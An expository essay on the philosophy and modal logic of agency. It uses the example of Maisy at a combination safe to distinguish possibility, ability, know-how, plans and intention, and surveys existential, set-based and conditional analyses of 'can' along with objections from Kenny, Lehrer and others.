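# What an agent can bring about, what it plans and what it can intend: modal accounts of agency

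## Five notions that are easily confused

Philosophers of action study what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to one. They call anyone who does things in this sense an agent, and a person is the standard example. Much of the subject concerns things an agent has not done and may never do, but could do, knows how to do, plans or intends. Modal accounts of agency analyse these matters using modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In ordinary speech, people often use the same words for several of them. "She can open it" may mean that nothing rules the event out, that she has the power to open it, or that she has learned the technique. We need to distinguish five notions: that an outcome is possible, that an agent is able to bring it about, that she knows how to, that she has a plan to, and that she intends to.

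One example can illustrate all five notions. A safe opens on the combination 448-961-5237. Maisy stands in front of it and wants to open it. She can dial any ten-digit number that somebody reads out to her, but she does not know the combination. Erik Carlson invented the safe in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999), and Schwarz (2020) added Maisy in *Ability and possibility*. Carlson was replying to Howard-Snyder (1997), who argued in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* that she cannot beat the chess grandmaster Anatoly Karpov, even though some sequence of moves would defeat him and she is physically able to play it. Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that "Ought" Implies "Can"?*, adds that the agent gets one attempt and has no time to find out the number. This stipulation is useful because without it Maisy could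 in principle try all ten billion combinations, which would take her a little over three hundred years at one per second.

### Is it possible that she opens the safe?

It is possible for Maisy to open the safe, because dialling the right number would open it and nothing stops her from dialling that number. Logicians make this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. In some of them, Maisy dials 448-961-5237 and the safe opens. A claim is possible if it is true at some relevant world, and necessary if it is true at all of them. The usual symbols are ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily". If p stands for "Maisy opens the safe", then ◇p is true. "If someone dials 448-961-5237, the safe opens" is necessary if the relevant worlds are ones where the lock works as it actually does. Each symbol can be defined using the other. For example, ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p,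 because saying that Maisy possibly opens the safe is the same as denying that she necessarily doesn't open it.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* shows why other worlds are needed. "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first is necessary. Whether a sentence is true here and now therefore does not determine whether it is necessary, so no truth table can define the box.

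These definitions depend on which worlds count as "relevant". Logicians specify this with an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that are possible from its standpoint. Usually these are the worlds that agree with it on the facts the speaker holds fixed. In a simple example from the textbook *Logic 2*, you cannot travel from Auckland to Sydney by train, because no world that keeps the ocean where it is contains the journey. Maisy opens the safe in some accessible worlds if we hold fixed only the lock and her working hands, but in none if we also hold fixed that she is about to dial her own telephone number.

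Knowledge fits the same framework. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the formula Kp, "the agent knows that p", is true at a world if p is true at every world compatible with the information the agent has there. In the entry's example, Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see, where there may also be a dog that never barks. Every world compatible with what she hears contains the hen, but only some contain the dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. Maisy's information leaves open ten billion combinations. At every world compatible with that information, some number opens the safe, so she knows that some number does. But no single number opens it at all of those worlds, so there is no number she knows to be the right one.

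There are many modal logics, because "necessarily" has many uses. Most of them build on a weak system called K, after the logician Saul Kripke, which adds two principles to ordinary propositional logic. Whatever the system proves is necessary: it proves "the safe is open or it is not", so it also proves that this is necessarily so. And necessity passes along necessary conditionals:

□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

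In the logic K, if the alarm necessarily rings whenever the safe opens, and the safe necessarily opens, then the alarm necessarily rings. A logic is normal if it is at least as strong as K. Some normal logics also include □A → A, and therefore A → ◇A, the principle that whatever happens is possible. □A → A suits necessity that comes from the circumstances but not obligation, since a library may require its readers to return every book on time and some will still be late.

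For the theory of ability, the part of K that causes most trouble is a principle about "or":

◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)

If "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. To prove this, suppose that neither A nor B is possible. Then not-A and not-B are both necessary, so it is necessary that neither A nor B holds, and "A or B" is not possible. The principle also follows from thinking in terms of worlds, because a world where "A or B" is true is a world where A is true or B is true. For example, if the last digit could be 6 or 7, then it could be 6 or it could be 7. Anyone who treats ability as a possibility of this normal kind has to accept the same principle for ability, but it is far from obvious that ability obeys it.

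### Is she able to open it?

There is a quick argument that Maisy is able to open the safe. She can dial any ten-digit number, 448-961-5237 is one of them, and dialling it is all that opening the safe takes. Yet the natural answer to "Can Maisy open the safe?" is no. Schwarz thinks "can" has two readings here, one for each answer. Even without a theory of those readings, it is clear that someone who answers "no" need not be denying that Maisy could open the safe by luck. They think she lacks something beyond that possibility.

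Something can also be possible without anyone having an ability. Schwarz gives the example of a statue on a ledge that "can easily fall", which means only that a certain accident could easily happen to it. Dispositions are more like abilities, and so easier to confuse with them. A glass is fragile if it is disposed to break when struck, even if it never breaks, much as a person keeps the ability to raise her arm while it hangs at her side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) separates the two on the grounds that abilities belong to agents and relate them to actions. The power to speak French is an ability because speaking is an action. Agents also have the power to understand a French sentence, but that power is not an ability, since understanding a sentence is not typically an action. In Maisy's room, then, the safe has a disposition to open when someone dials the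 right number, and Maisy has an ability to dial. The distinction has borderline cases because the notions of agent and action do. It is also provisional, because some philosophers argue that abilities are a special sort of disposition.

Ability can be general or specific. A trained tennis player at the service line with a ball and a racquet has the specific ability to serve, because she is in a position to do so now. If she were miles from any court and had no racquet, she would still have the general ability to serve, since she has the training and has done it many times, but she would have no present opportunity to use it.

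Philosophers disagree about whether to explain specific abilities in terms of general ones or the other way round. On one proposal, a specific ability is a general ability plus some further condition, such as an opportunity. John Maier has suggested instead that to have a general ability is to have the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances. "General ability" also has more than one sense. Schwarz imagines a pianist, Charley, on an Arctic expedition without a piano. Charley can play the piano in the sense in which the tennis player can serve. If he breaks his arm, we may say that he can still play or that for now he can't, depending on whether we hold the broken arm fixed. We might even say that he can play if he has never had a lesson, when the question is which instruments he could learn given a disability. Accessibility can account for all these readings, since each holds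 different facts fixed.

It does not handle Maisy's case so easily. Unlike the tennis player, she has the equipment right in front of her. Schwarz thinks she has the skill and the opportunity and lacks only information. It is not obvious why a lack of information should take away an ability, since every movement of her fingers is still as possible as before.

### Know-how, plans and intentions

Maisy knows how to work a dial, but on any ordinary understanding she does not know how to open this safe. On the account usually traced to Gilbert Ryle, this just repeats the verdict that she isn't able to open it, because knowing how to do something is being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold instead that know-how is knowledge of a fact, namely that some way of acting is a way to do the thing. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities, adapted from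 theirs, supports distinguishing know-how from ability. A retired ski instructor can no longer get down the slope, but she can still teach others, and it is natural to credit her with knowing how to ski. The usual reply is that she is still able to ski in the sense that she would succeed in suitable circumstances. That may be right, but it preserves the link between know-how and ability by using a rather generous notion of ability, on which being able to ski is compatible with never skiing again.

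The word "plan" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a recipe or an adopted plan. A recipe is a course of action that leads to the goal, whether or not anyone has thought of it. "Dial 448-961-5237" is a recipe for opening the safe. An adopted plan is a state of mind in which an agent is committed to a course of action. Maisy can have an adopted plan without a recipe. For example, she may have decided to dial her telephone number and hope it works. If she had a free afternoon instead of a single attempt, she might adopt a better plan, such as searching the desk for a slip of paper and dialing whatever number is on it. That plan doesn't specify the number, but it is normal for plans to have such gaps.

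Intending to do something is more than wanting to do it. Maisy wants the safe open, but to intend to open it is to be settled on doing so, which on Michael Bratman's view is a commitment that shapes her further planning. Intuitions differ on whether she can be settled on opening the safe, or only on trying to, when she has one guess among ten billion. It is clearer that intending to dial the number is not the same as intending to open the safe, even though dialling the number opens it. Suppose a colleague asks her to test the dial with the digits 448-961-5237, and she doesn't know that they are the combination. She intends to dial them, but she doesn't intend to open the safe.

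Small changes to the story make the answers differ more. Every column in the table is about opening the safe, and the facts about the door stay the same.

| Situation | Possible? | Able? | Knows how? | Has adopted a plan? | Can intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maisy has one attempt and does not know the combination | yes | disputed | no | at most a plan to guess | disputed |
| She knows the combination but has lost interest | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
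| She knows the combination; someone has welded the door shut, and she has not noticed | no | no | arguably | yes | yes |
| She knows the combination and knows about the weld | no | no | arguably | no | doubtful |

The two cases with the weld differ only in what Maisy believes. Possibility and ability are the same in both, but once she finds out about the weld, she loses her plan and perhaps her capacity to intend. That capacity is only "arguably" lost, as with the ski instructor, because the weld has not made her forget anything.

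### What hangs on the differences

Moral philosophers usually accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. The principle's implications depend on which sense of "can" is meant. Suppose that Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe. If being able to dial the number were enough, the principle would give her no excuse. Yet nobody would blame her for leaving the safe shut, so Schwarz concludes that duties require a more demanding kind of ability. Andrić argues similarly from Eric Wiland's example of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. You can press every key needed to type it. If that meant you could write it, you would surely have a duty to, but you don't. Deliberation depends on something different again, because an agent chooses only among the acts she takes to be open to her. Schwarz describes Dotty, who is alone in a room with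 one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can walk out, and anyone who knew the door was unlocked could sensibly advise her to, but while she believes it is locked, leaving is not one of the options she is choosing between.

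## Ability as a kind of possibility, and Kenny's objections

The quick argument that Maisy can open the safe relies on a simple theory of what "can" means:

S can do A if and only if S does A at some world compatible with the relevant facts.

Philosophers call this the existential analysis, because it requires only that one such world exist. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, trace it to Risto Hilpinen (1969), David Lewis (1976) and Angelika Kratzer (1977), and regard it as the orthodox view. The analysis treats ability as a diamond, or possibility operator, so it implies that Maisy can open the safe.

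### Which facts are relevant

Lewis thought that the context of a conversation determines which facts matter. In a passage quoted in Mandelkern's *Week 1* (2024), Lewis says that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he can, since nothing about his larynx or nervous system rules it out. He then warns the reader not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he has had no training. Both verdicts, that he can speak Finnish and that he can't, are right, because he speaks it at some worlds that match ours in the anatomy of his throat, but at none that also match it in his lack of training.

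The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, who is fit to ride her bicycle, but someone has stolen it. If we want to know whether she could join a cycling club, we hold fixed her body and her skill, and she can ride it. If we want to know how she will get home tonight, we also hold fixed the theft, and she can't. But the analysis may not capture what an ability is, because Jane's powers presumably don't depend on what other people happen to be talking about, even if the truth of the sentence "Jane can ride her bicycle" does.

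In Kratzer's version, context supplies some facts and a ranking of the worlds compatible with them, for instance by how normal the worlds are or how well they obey some rules. "S can do A" is true if S does A at one of the best-ranked worlds. A major attraction of this account is that it gives "can" the same meaning everywhere. "You can go now" gives permission and "hydrangeas can grow here" describes the soil and climate, but the two uses of "can" differ only in the facts and ranking that context supplies.

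The diamond also has to be relative to an agent. "John can stand while Ernie balances on his shoulders" and "Ernie can balance on John's shoulders while John stands" describe the same scene, but the first is about John's ability and the second about Ernie's, and one could be true without the other.

### The lucky dart player

In the 1970s, Anthony Kenny argued that no choice of facts could rescue the analysis, because ability breaks laws that possibility obeys. His first target was the principle that whoever does something is able to do it:

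A → ◇A

A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime, Kenny says, without having the ability to hit it. Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed and was right half the time. When he guessed correctly, he spelled the word without being able to spell it. Pope Pius XII could not, in the normal sense, speak English, but he gave American servicemen speeches in English that he had learned by heart. Kenny allows that one performance is sometimes enough to show ability, if the feat is too hard to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow on a tightrope. Some philosophers insist that the darts player was able to hit the bull on that one throw, but we can grant Kenny's point for the sake of argument.

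Logically, this objection is easy to answer. A → ◇A is the characteristic law of the system T, which describes models in which every world is accessible from itself. The weaker system K drops that condition. If the logic of ability is K, the lucky throw can be modelled as happening at a world that is not accessible from itself, where the law fails. K also lacks the law ◇◇A → ◇A, which Kenny rejected too. His example was that he could not tell a German department that he spoke German just because three years of courses would teach him.

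But it is hard to see why a world would not be accessible from itself. The accessible worlds were supposed to be those compatible with certain facts, and the actual world is compatible with all the facts. As Mandelkern points out, the law can fail only if we hold fixed something that is not a fact.

One candidate is a restriction to worlds where things go normally. Mandelkern and colleagues test this with Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. The restriction might explain why she can't hit the bullseye, since she doesn't hit it at any normal world. However, Susie speaks English, so she can certainly utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", which would be at least as abnormal for a small child as hitting a bullseye. A restriction that excludes the bullseye therefore seems to exclude the sentence as well. So K can accommodate Kenny's first objection,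 but the existential analysis still needs an account of which worlds to leave out.

### The red or black card

Kenny's second target was the principle about "or":

◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)

Given a pack of cards, Kenny says, he can pick out on request a card that is either red or black. He can't pick out a red card on request, and he can't pick out a black one. (The cards are presumably face down.) Call the person with the cards Leo. The existential analysis leads to trouble in five steps:

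1. Leo can pick a card that is red or black.
2. So there is an accessible world, w, at which he picks a card that is red or black.
3. At w, he picks a red card or he picks a black card.
4. If he picks a red card at w, then there is an accessible world at which he picks a red card, so he can pick a red card. If he picks a black card at w, then by the same reasoning he can pick a black card.
5. So Leo can pick a red card, or he can pick a black card.

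Step 1 is true and step 5 seems false. Steps 2 and 4 apply the analysis, once in each direction, and step 3 uses only the meaning of "or". Replacing T with K, the weakest normal logic, doesn't help, because the argument never assumes that any world is accessible from itself. It works whichever worlds are accessible, as long as one accessible world is enough for ability. Kenny concluded that, if possible-worlds semantics tells us what possibility is, "ability is not any kind of possibility".

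"We can speak Dutch or French with each other" suggests that we can speak Dutch and that we can speak French. Linguists call this a free choice reading, and someone who hears step 1 that way will think it false. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability, free choice, and distribution*, shows that we can't simply add free choice to a standard modal logic as a law, because any ability would then follow from any other. If Ann can whistle, then she can whistle or fly, because every world where she whistles is one where she whistles or flies. Free choice would then imply that she can fly.

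Kenny's dartboard version avoids the problem. In Willer's version of the example, from *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, Mary is skilled enough to hit the board but not any particular region of it. Hitting the board means hitting its top or lower half, but we can report what she can do without using the word "or".

Mandelkern and colleagues' own theory of ability, based on what would happen if the agent tried various actions, also implies the principle about "or" for abilities on a particular occasion, and they defend this result. On their view, it is determinately true that Leo can draw a red card right now or can draw a black card right now, but there may be no fact about which. That would explain why we hesitate to assert either one. They think the principle does fail for general abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a general ability requires having the ability on the occasion in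 more than half of normal situations. Leo can draw a red-or-black card in all of them, but a red one in only about half, and likewise a black one. This position is consistent, but it implies that on each occasion Leo has one of two abilities that he would deny having, and most people who find Kenny's example convincing won't want to accept that.

### Brown's sets of worlds

Kenny briefly considered whether ability might be a box rather than a diamond, where the accessible worlds are those in which the agent exercises all her abilities. This doesn't work, because John can be a smoker and can be a non-smoker, but there is no world where he is both.

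Mark Brown's proposal in *On the logic of ability* (1988) combines a diamond with a box. In ordinary models accessibility runs from a world to other worlds. In Brown's it runs from a world to sets of worlds:

At a world w, S can do A if and only if some set accessible from w contains only worlds where S does A.

The diamond corresponds to "some set" and the box to "every world". Brown's motivation was that being able to hit the bull's-eye means more than possibly succeeding. It means that "my success is (at least) reliable" (quoted in Mandelkern 2024, *Week 2*). We can naturally think of each set as containing the ways things might turn out if the agent does one of the things open to her. Stit logics later built such sets out of the agent's choices.

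The principle about "or" now fails. Let r be a world where Leo draws a red card, b one where he draws a black card, and n one where he leaves the pack alone. Let the accessible sets be {r, b} and {n}. Leo draws a card that is red or black at every world in {r, b}, so he can draw a card that is red or black. But he can't draw a red card, because neither set contains only worlds where he draws one. He can't draw a black card for the same reason. Step 4 of the card argument no longer follows, since one world where he draws red is not enough. For a conjuror who can find either colour at will, we would add the sets {r} and {b}.

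The same model handles lucky success. Suppose that r is the actual world. Leo then draws a red card without being able to, and this requires no false assumption, since r is in one of the accessible sets. Brown's logic is not normal, because it lacks a law of K, but it still uses only possible worlds. If every accessible set had exactly one member, Brown's analysis would reduce to the existential one.

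Another of Kenny's examples remains a problem for Brown's semantics. Kenny says that the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not the power to bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed. On Brown's semantics the President has both powers, because "destroyed or not destroyed" is true throughout every set. Mandelkern finds the example persuasive for "can bring it about that" but is unsure that it extends to plain "can".

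### "Cannot but" and other objections to Brown

Every "can" should have a dual, formed by putting one "not" before it and another after it, just as □p means ¬◇¬p. Mandelkern and colleagues argue that English expresses the dual of the "can" of ability with "cannot but". "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she will eat one whatever she tries to do. "I have to sneeze" can mean something similar. The existential analysis accounts for this, because if there is no relevant world where Ginger doesn't eat a cookie, then she eats one in all of them.

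On Brown's analysis, the sentence means that there is no accessible set throughout which Ginger doesn't eat a cookie, so every accessible set has at least one world where she eats one. This condition is much too weak. Suppose Leo has to draw a single card, and the only accessible set is {r, b}, where he draws a red card in r and a black one in b. The analysis then implies both that he cannot but draw a red card and that he cannot but draw a black one. According to Mandelkern and colleagues, Brown accepted this kind of result and said that the dual of "can" is "might", which they find implausible.

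They are right that "cannot but" doesn't mean "might", but it is less clear that "cannot but" is exactly the dual of "can". If it were, "Bob can't hit the bullseye" would mean the same as "Bob cannot but not hit the bullseye". Willer points out that the second sounds stronger, as if something compelled Bob to avoid the bullseye, whereas the first is true of someone who is trying hard but is bad at darts. Willer explains the difference by taking "cannot but not" to be about refraining from an action, which involves more than failing to do it. Brown could perhaps use a similar distinction to deny that "cannot but" is simply the dual of "can", but he would then need another account of compulsion.

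Ordinary negation is also awkward for Brown. "Mary cannot hit the bullseye, but she might" sounds odd, yet on his semantics it should be acceptable, because the first half means only that no accessible set guarantees a hit.

Another objection is that Brown's theory is too strict, since people with an ability sometimes fail. A good surgeon has the ability to perform an operation even if it goes wrong one time in a hundred. If the set includes a case where it goes wrong, Brown's theory implies that she can't perform it.

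### Recent theories with sets

Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, keeps Brown's structure but makes the sets smaller. An agent has what Kikkert calls local control over an act if she has the option of doing it in such a way that she would also succeed in all the nearest scenarios. Failures in more distant scenarios don't matter, so the surgeon may still have the ability.

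Kikkert requires success in all nearby scenarios, rather than a high proportion of them, because small risks add up. If a translator has a 99 per cent chance of getting each sentence right, and the mistakes are independent, her chance of translating a text of two hundred sentences without a mistake is about 13 per cent. On the proportional view, she could exercise her ability to translate each sentence and still be merely lucky to have translated the text.

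Kikkert distinguishes local control over an act from how widely the act is available. A learner driver may park with good control in the one spot where she has practised but have few options elsewhere. Rolling a number below six with a fair die is available almost anywhere, but nobody controls the result.

Kaufmann, in *Perspectives on possibility modals*, gives a more definite account of where the sets come from. Context picks out an agent, and we divide the accessible worlds into cells, so that two worlds are in the same cell if the agent makes the same choices at both. With C for the collection of cells and ⟦A⟧ for the set of worlds where A is true, the rule is:

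"Can A" is true if and only if some non-empty X in C is a subset of ⟦A⟧.

Kaufmann calls this a plural semantics because "can" ranges over groups of worlds instead of single ones. Her main example is a well-known puzzle about ten miners threatened by rising flood water. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but we don't know which, and we have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. "We can block shaft A" is true, and so is "we can block shaft B", but "we can block the shaft they are in" seems false. The existential analysis makes it true, since at some world we block A and the miners are in A. But the cell for blocking A also has a world where the miners are in B, and the cell for blocking B has one where they are in A. So no cell contains only worlds where we block the shaft the miners are in.

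This depends on letting the miners' location vary within a cell. If we held fixed that they are in shaft A, blocking A would guarantee that we block the right one. Similarly, moving from worlds to sets does not by itself settle whether Maisy can open the safe, because the answer depends on whether the combination varies within a cell. If the combination is fixed, the cell in which she dials 448-961-5237 contains only worlds where the safe opens, so she can open it. She can't if the combination varies as her information allows.

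When no agent's choices are at issue, Kaufmann treats "nature" as the one who chooses. Nature controls everything, so each cell contains one world and "can" expresses ordinary possibility. This restores the single meaning for "can" that Kratzer wanted and Brown's theory seemed to give up. Negation is again a problem. The theory correctly makes "We cannot block the shaft they are in" true. But "Mary cannot sing 'First Love' recognizably" seems to imply that she won't, and on the theory it means only that no choice of hers guarantees that she will. Kaufmann considers switching to nature's one-world cells whenever "can" is negated. That would also give the right meaning for "cannot but", but it would make the sentence about the shaft false again. Kaufmann finds the switch somewhat stipulative and leaves the problem open.

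### Ordinary possibility with something added

Willer points out that the principle about "or" fails for Mary but holds for her dart. If the dart can hit the board, then it can hit the top half or it can hit the lower half. This suggests that the diamond is fine and that the failure comes from what it means for an agent to do something.

Schwarz develops this idea while keeping the existential analysis. He says that context restricts both which worlds are accessible and what counts as doing the act. If accidental openings don't count, "Maisy can open the safe" is false because there is no accessible world where she opens it in a way that counts. In other sentences, accidental performances do count. For example, "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds" doesn't mean that he can produce exactly that time at will.

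This blocks the card argument about Leo at step 3. At w he non-accidentally picks a card that is red or black. It happens to be red, but he doesn't non-accidentally pick a red card. Write D for "the agent non-accidentally brings it about that". Then ◇D(A ∨ B) can be true while ◇DA and ◇DB are both false. This is consistent with K, which lets us infer ◇DA ∨ ◇DB from ◇(DA ∨ DB) but not from ◇D(A ∨ B). Kenny himself had suggested that it might help to separate possibility from action in this way and write "I can bring it about that p" as ◇Dp.

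Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, measures the luck involved in a success. Suppose a hunter hits a pigeon on a distant roof. Leaving out close situations in which he intentionally doesn't hit it, the fragility of his success is the proportion of the remaining close situations in which he doesn't hit it. If he fails in nineteen out of twenty, the fragility is 0.95. "He can hit the pigeon" is true if and only if at some relevant world he hits it with a fragility below a threshold, which varies with context. One world is still enough, but whether it counts depends on what happens in the situations close to it. In effect, this replaces the box in Brown's analysis of "can" with a looser requirement on the act.

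This amounts to an analysis of ability only if we can state the addition without presupposing ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that the existential analysis in general is circular if the only restriction that works is "compatible with what is in the agent's power". "Not by accident" is less obviously circular, but it is hard to say why Leo's drawing a red card was an accident without mentioning that he had no control over the colour.

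## Ability as success if one tried, and whether it needs control

The idea that a person's abilities depend on her will is much older than possible-worlds semantics. In a passage from 1748 quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". He thought that everyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has it. In 1912, G. E. Moore turned this into an account of "can", in terms of what a person would do if she chose to. In most later versions, trying takes the place of choosing:

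S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

Philosophers call this the conditional analysis. Much of its appeal came from the debate about free will. Determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, seems to imply that nobody can do anything except what she actually does. Suppose Ann stayed at home last night. Even if determinism is true, it may be true that she would have gone out if she had tried to, and on the conditional analysis that is enough for her to have been able to go out. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, quote A. J. Ayer defending free will in this way in 1954. Defenders of the analysis hoped to explain a puzzling kind of possibility using ordinary claims about what would have happened.

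The analysis also gives plausible results for Susie, the child at the dartboard. If she tried to say "The world is everything that is the case", she would say it, so she can. It isn't clear that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, so it isn't clear that she can. We don't need to decide whether it would be more abnormal for her to say the sentence or to hit the bullseye.

A conditional like "if Susie tried, she would succeed" is true if she succeeds in the closest world where she tries, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from ours. If she actually tries, that world is the actual one. The conditional analysis of ability is therefore arguably a special case of the possible-worlds approach, in which the agent's trying determines the relevant world.

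### The red sweets and the missed putt

Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of red sugar balls, which he can't bring himself to touch, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it, since the closest world where he chooses to is presumably one where he doesn't have the aversion. Likewise, if he had tried to take one, he would have succeeded. So the analysis wrongly implies that he can take one.

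Mandelkern and colleagues aren't completely convinced that the man would succeed if he tried, given his phobia. A variant with a man in a coma is harder to reject. If he tried to take a walk, he would be conscious and so would succeed, but he can't take a walk while he is in the coma.

The analysis seems to leave out whether the person can try. In 1973, Donald Davidson suggested replacing trying with beliefs and desires, because it makes no sense to ask whether someone can "do" a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't help with Larry, because his trouble is that he can't desire a red sweet.

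Another kind of case, from J. L. Austin, suggests that people can do things they wouldn't do if they tried. A good golfer tries to hole a short putt and misses, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. But the putt was easy for a player like him, and most of us would say he was able to hole it. A defender of the analysis can reply that the golfer has the general ability to hole such putts and lacked only the specific ability on this occasion. This is consistent, but it is strange to say that a good golfer with a putter in his hand and the ball near the hole was not in a position to hole it.

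People can sometimes do things that they would fail to do if they tried. A healthy person can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally. Or suppose that the wires in a lift are crossed, so that the second-floor button takes Susie to the third floor and vice versa, and she doesn't know. If she tried to go to the second floor, she would end up on the third. Yet she can get to the second floor, because she would get there if she tried to go to the third.

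### Some available action

The lift suggests a repair, which Roderick Chisholm considered in 1964 and Mandelkern and colleagues developed into what they call the act conditional analysis. The action that the agent tries need not be the one we are asking about:

"S can do A" is true at w if and only if ∃B ∈ Av: S does A at f(w, S tries to do B).

Here Av is the set of actions that are "practically available" to S in the context, and f selects the closest world to w where S tries to do B. In words, there is some available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B. Susie can get to the second floor because trying to go to the third is available. The healthy person can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to play the piano for a few minutes. When the only available action that would lead to A is A itself, the theory gives the same result as the simple analysis.

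What the theory implies now depends on which actions are available. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that an action is typically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing A, or as a way of not doing A. Given his phobia, Larry couldn't reasonably decide to take a sweet, so that action isn't available to him. The theory then implies that he can't take one, even if he would succeed if he tried.

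Which actions are available also depends on the conversation. Suppose John tells Ann that he isn't able to come to dinner because he is going to a film. This seems true, although he would get to dinner if he tried. If Ann answers, "Of course you're able to, just skip the film", that seems true too. According to the theory, her answer makes available an action that John's decision had excluded.

Mandelkern and colleagues describe a golfer, Jones, who aims to the left of a tree and misses because of a freak gust of wind. He would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right, so he was able to make it, provided that aiming to the right was available. Jones didn't know that the gust was coming, but he did know that aiming to the right would work in such a gust. Their theory therefore has two readings of "can". On the subjective reading, an action is available only if the agent knows, given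 what she knows of her situation, that it is a way of doing A. On the objective reading, we describe her situation with all the relevant facts, including ones she doesn't know, and ask what she knows how to do in a situation like that. Jones could make the shot only on the objective reading. The same analysis applies to the golfer who missed the putt, if there was a slightly different line that he would have managed to hit.

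An objective reading still requires skill. Suppose Susie plays against Smith, an expert, and neither knows that the darts are heavier than usual. "Smith is able to hit the bullseye, he just has to compensate for the weight" sounds true, but the same sentence about Susie doesn't, even though it is possible for either of them to hit it.

### Does "available" already mean "able"?

Kearl and Wallace change Lehrer's case so that the agent doesn't know about her phobia. Mari's well-meaning therapist has systematically misled her into believing that red sweets bother her no more than they bother anyone else. Someone offers her a bowl of them. It would be reasonable for her to decide to take one, so taking one is available on the subjective reading. If she tried, she would succeed. The theory therefore implies that she can take a sweet, but she is as unable to try as Larry is.

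The objective reading avoids this result because the relevant facts include Mari's phobia. The phobia presumably makes the action unavailable by leaving her unable to try. Critics of the theory argue that this creates a dilemma. If availability doesn't require that the agent be able to try, cases like Mari's refute the theory. If it does, the theory relies on an ability that it hasn't explained, and whatever explains that ability might also explain ability in general, without any conditional.

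Kearl and Wallace put the point in terms of basic actions, which one can perform without having to do anything else first, such as raising an arm or deciding where to have lunch. The act conditional analysis explains how Jones can make a shot by appealing to his ability to try to aim to the right, but it doesn't explain that ability. They also take up Barbara Vetter's suggestion that some abilities don't involve trying. A graceful running back may go through a gap in the defence without trying to do anything in particular. If we insist that he did try in some very thin sense, it is hard to see how trying could be the foundation for a theory of agency.

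Mandelkern and colleagues could accept most of this. They admit that facts about an agent's abilities might influence which actions count as available, and they describe their aim as elucidation, not reduction. That seems reasonable for a theory of what "can" means, but it doesn't help Ayer. Someone who believes that determinism left Ann unable even to try to go out won't be persuaded by the claim that she would have gone out if she had tried.

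### Success and control

The conditional analysis also has a consequence about luck. Suppose Susie throws wildly at the bullseye and hits it. She tried, so the closest world where she tries is the actual one, and there she succeeds. It follows that she was able to hit it. In general:

Success: if S tries to do A and does A, then S was able to do A.

The existential analysis implies this too, as long as the actual world is among the relevant ones. The act conditional analysis does too, as long as what the agent actually tried was available. The principle Kenny targets, A → ◇A, is a little stronger because it also covers things people do without trying. The dispute is about Susie's ability to hit the bullseye on that one throw. Nobody thinks a single hit would give her the general ability to hit bullseyes.

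Boylan's *Abilities and Success* gives two reasons why it is tempting to accept Success, the principle that doing something implies being able to do it. Once I have hit the bullseye by a fluke, you have to concede that I was able to hit it on that throw. And "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I might" sounds incoherent, as we would expect if Success were true.

But Boylan thinks Success is false. Before the throw, "I can hit the bullseye" is a strong claim, because it suggests that the result is under my control. Suppose a fairly bad player never misses the board entirely, and divide the board into a million numbered regions. He is going to hit one of them, so if Success is true, there is some tiny region that he is able to hit on this throw. That would be an incredibly strong claim to make about a player who can only be relied on to hit the board.

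Philosophers who think that ability needs control have built control into "can" in several ways. Melissa Fusco (2020) makes it part of the truth conditions. As Mandelkern (2024) summarises her view in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, S can do A if, in some future that is still possible, S's powers necessitate that S does A. Like Brown's account, this combines a possibility operator (a diamond) with a necessity operator (a box). Susie may hit the bullseye, but her powers don't guarantee it in any possible future.

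Others set a threshold. Willer requires a good chance of success if the agent tries. Romy Jaster (2020) defends what she calls a success view, which in a simplified form is:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A.

Susie fails this test. The golfer passes, because one miss barely changes the proportion. Larry is still a problem for the simplified version, since he presumably takes a sweet in most situations where he intends to. A fuller version would have to exclude those situations or add a condition on whether he could form the intention.

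A third group treats control as a presupposition, something that a sentence takes for granted whether we assert it or deny it. "Ben knows that Clem won" and "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" both take for granted that Clem won. Santorio notes in *Ability as Dependence Modality* that if Ava has never thrown a dart before, "Ava is able to hit the target on this throw" and "Ava is not able to hit the target on this throw" both sound wrong. We can explain both if "able" presupposes control, which Ava lacks. We can also explain, without accepting Success, why "Susie can't hit the bullseye, but she might" sounds bad, because "can't" carries the same false presupposition as "can".

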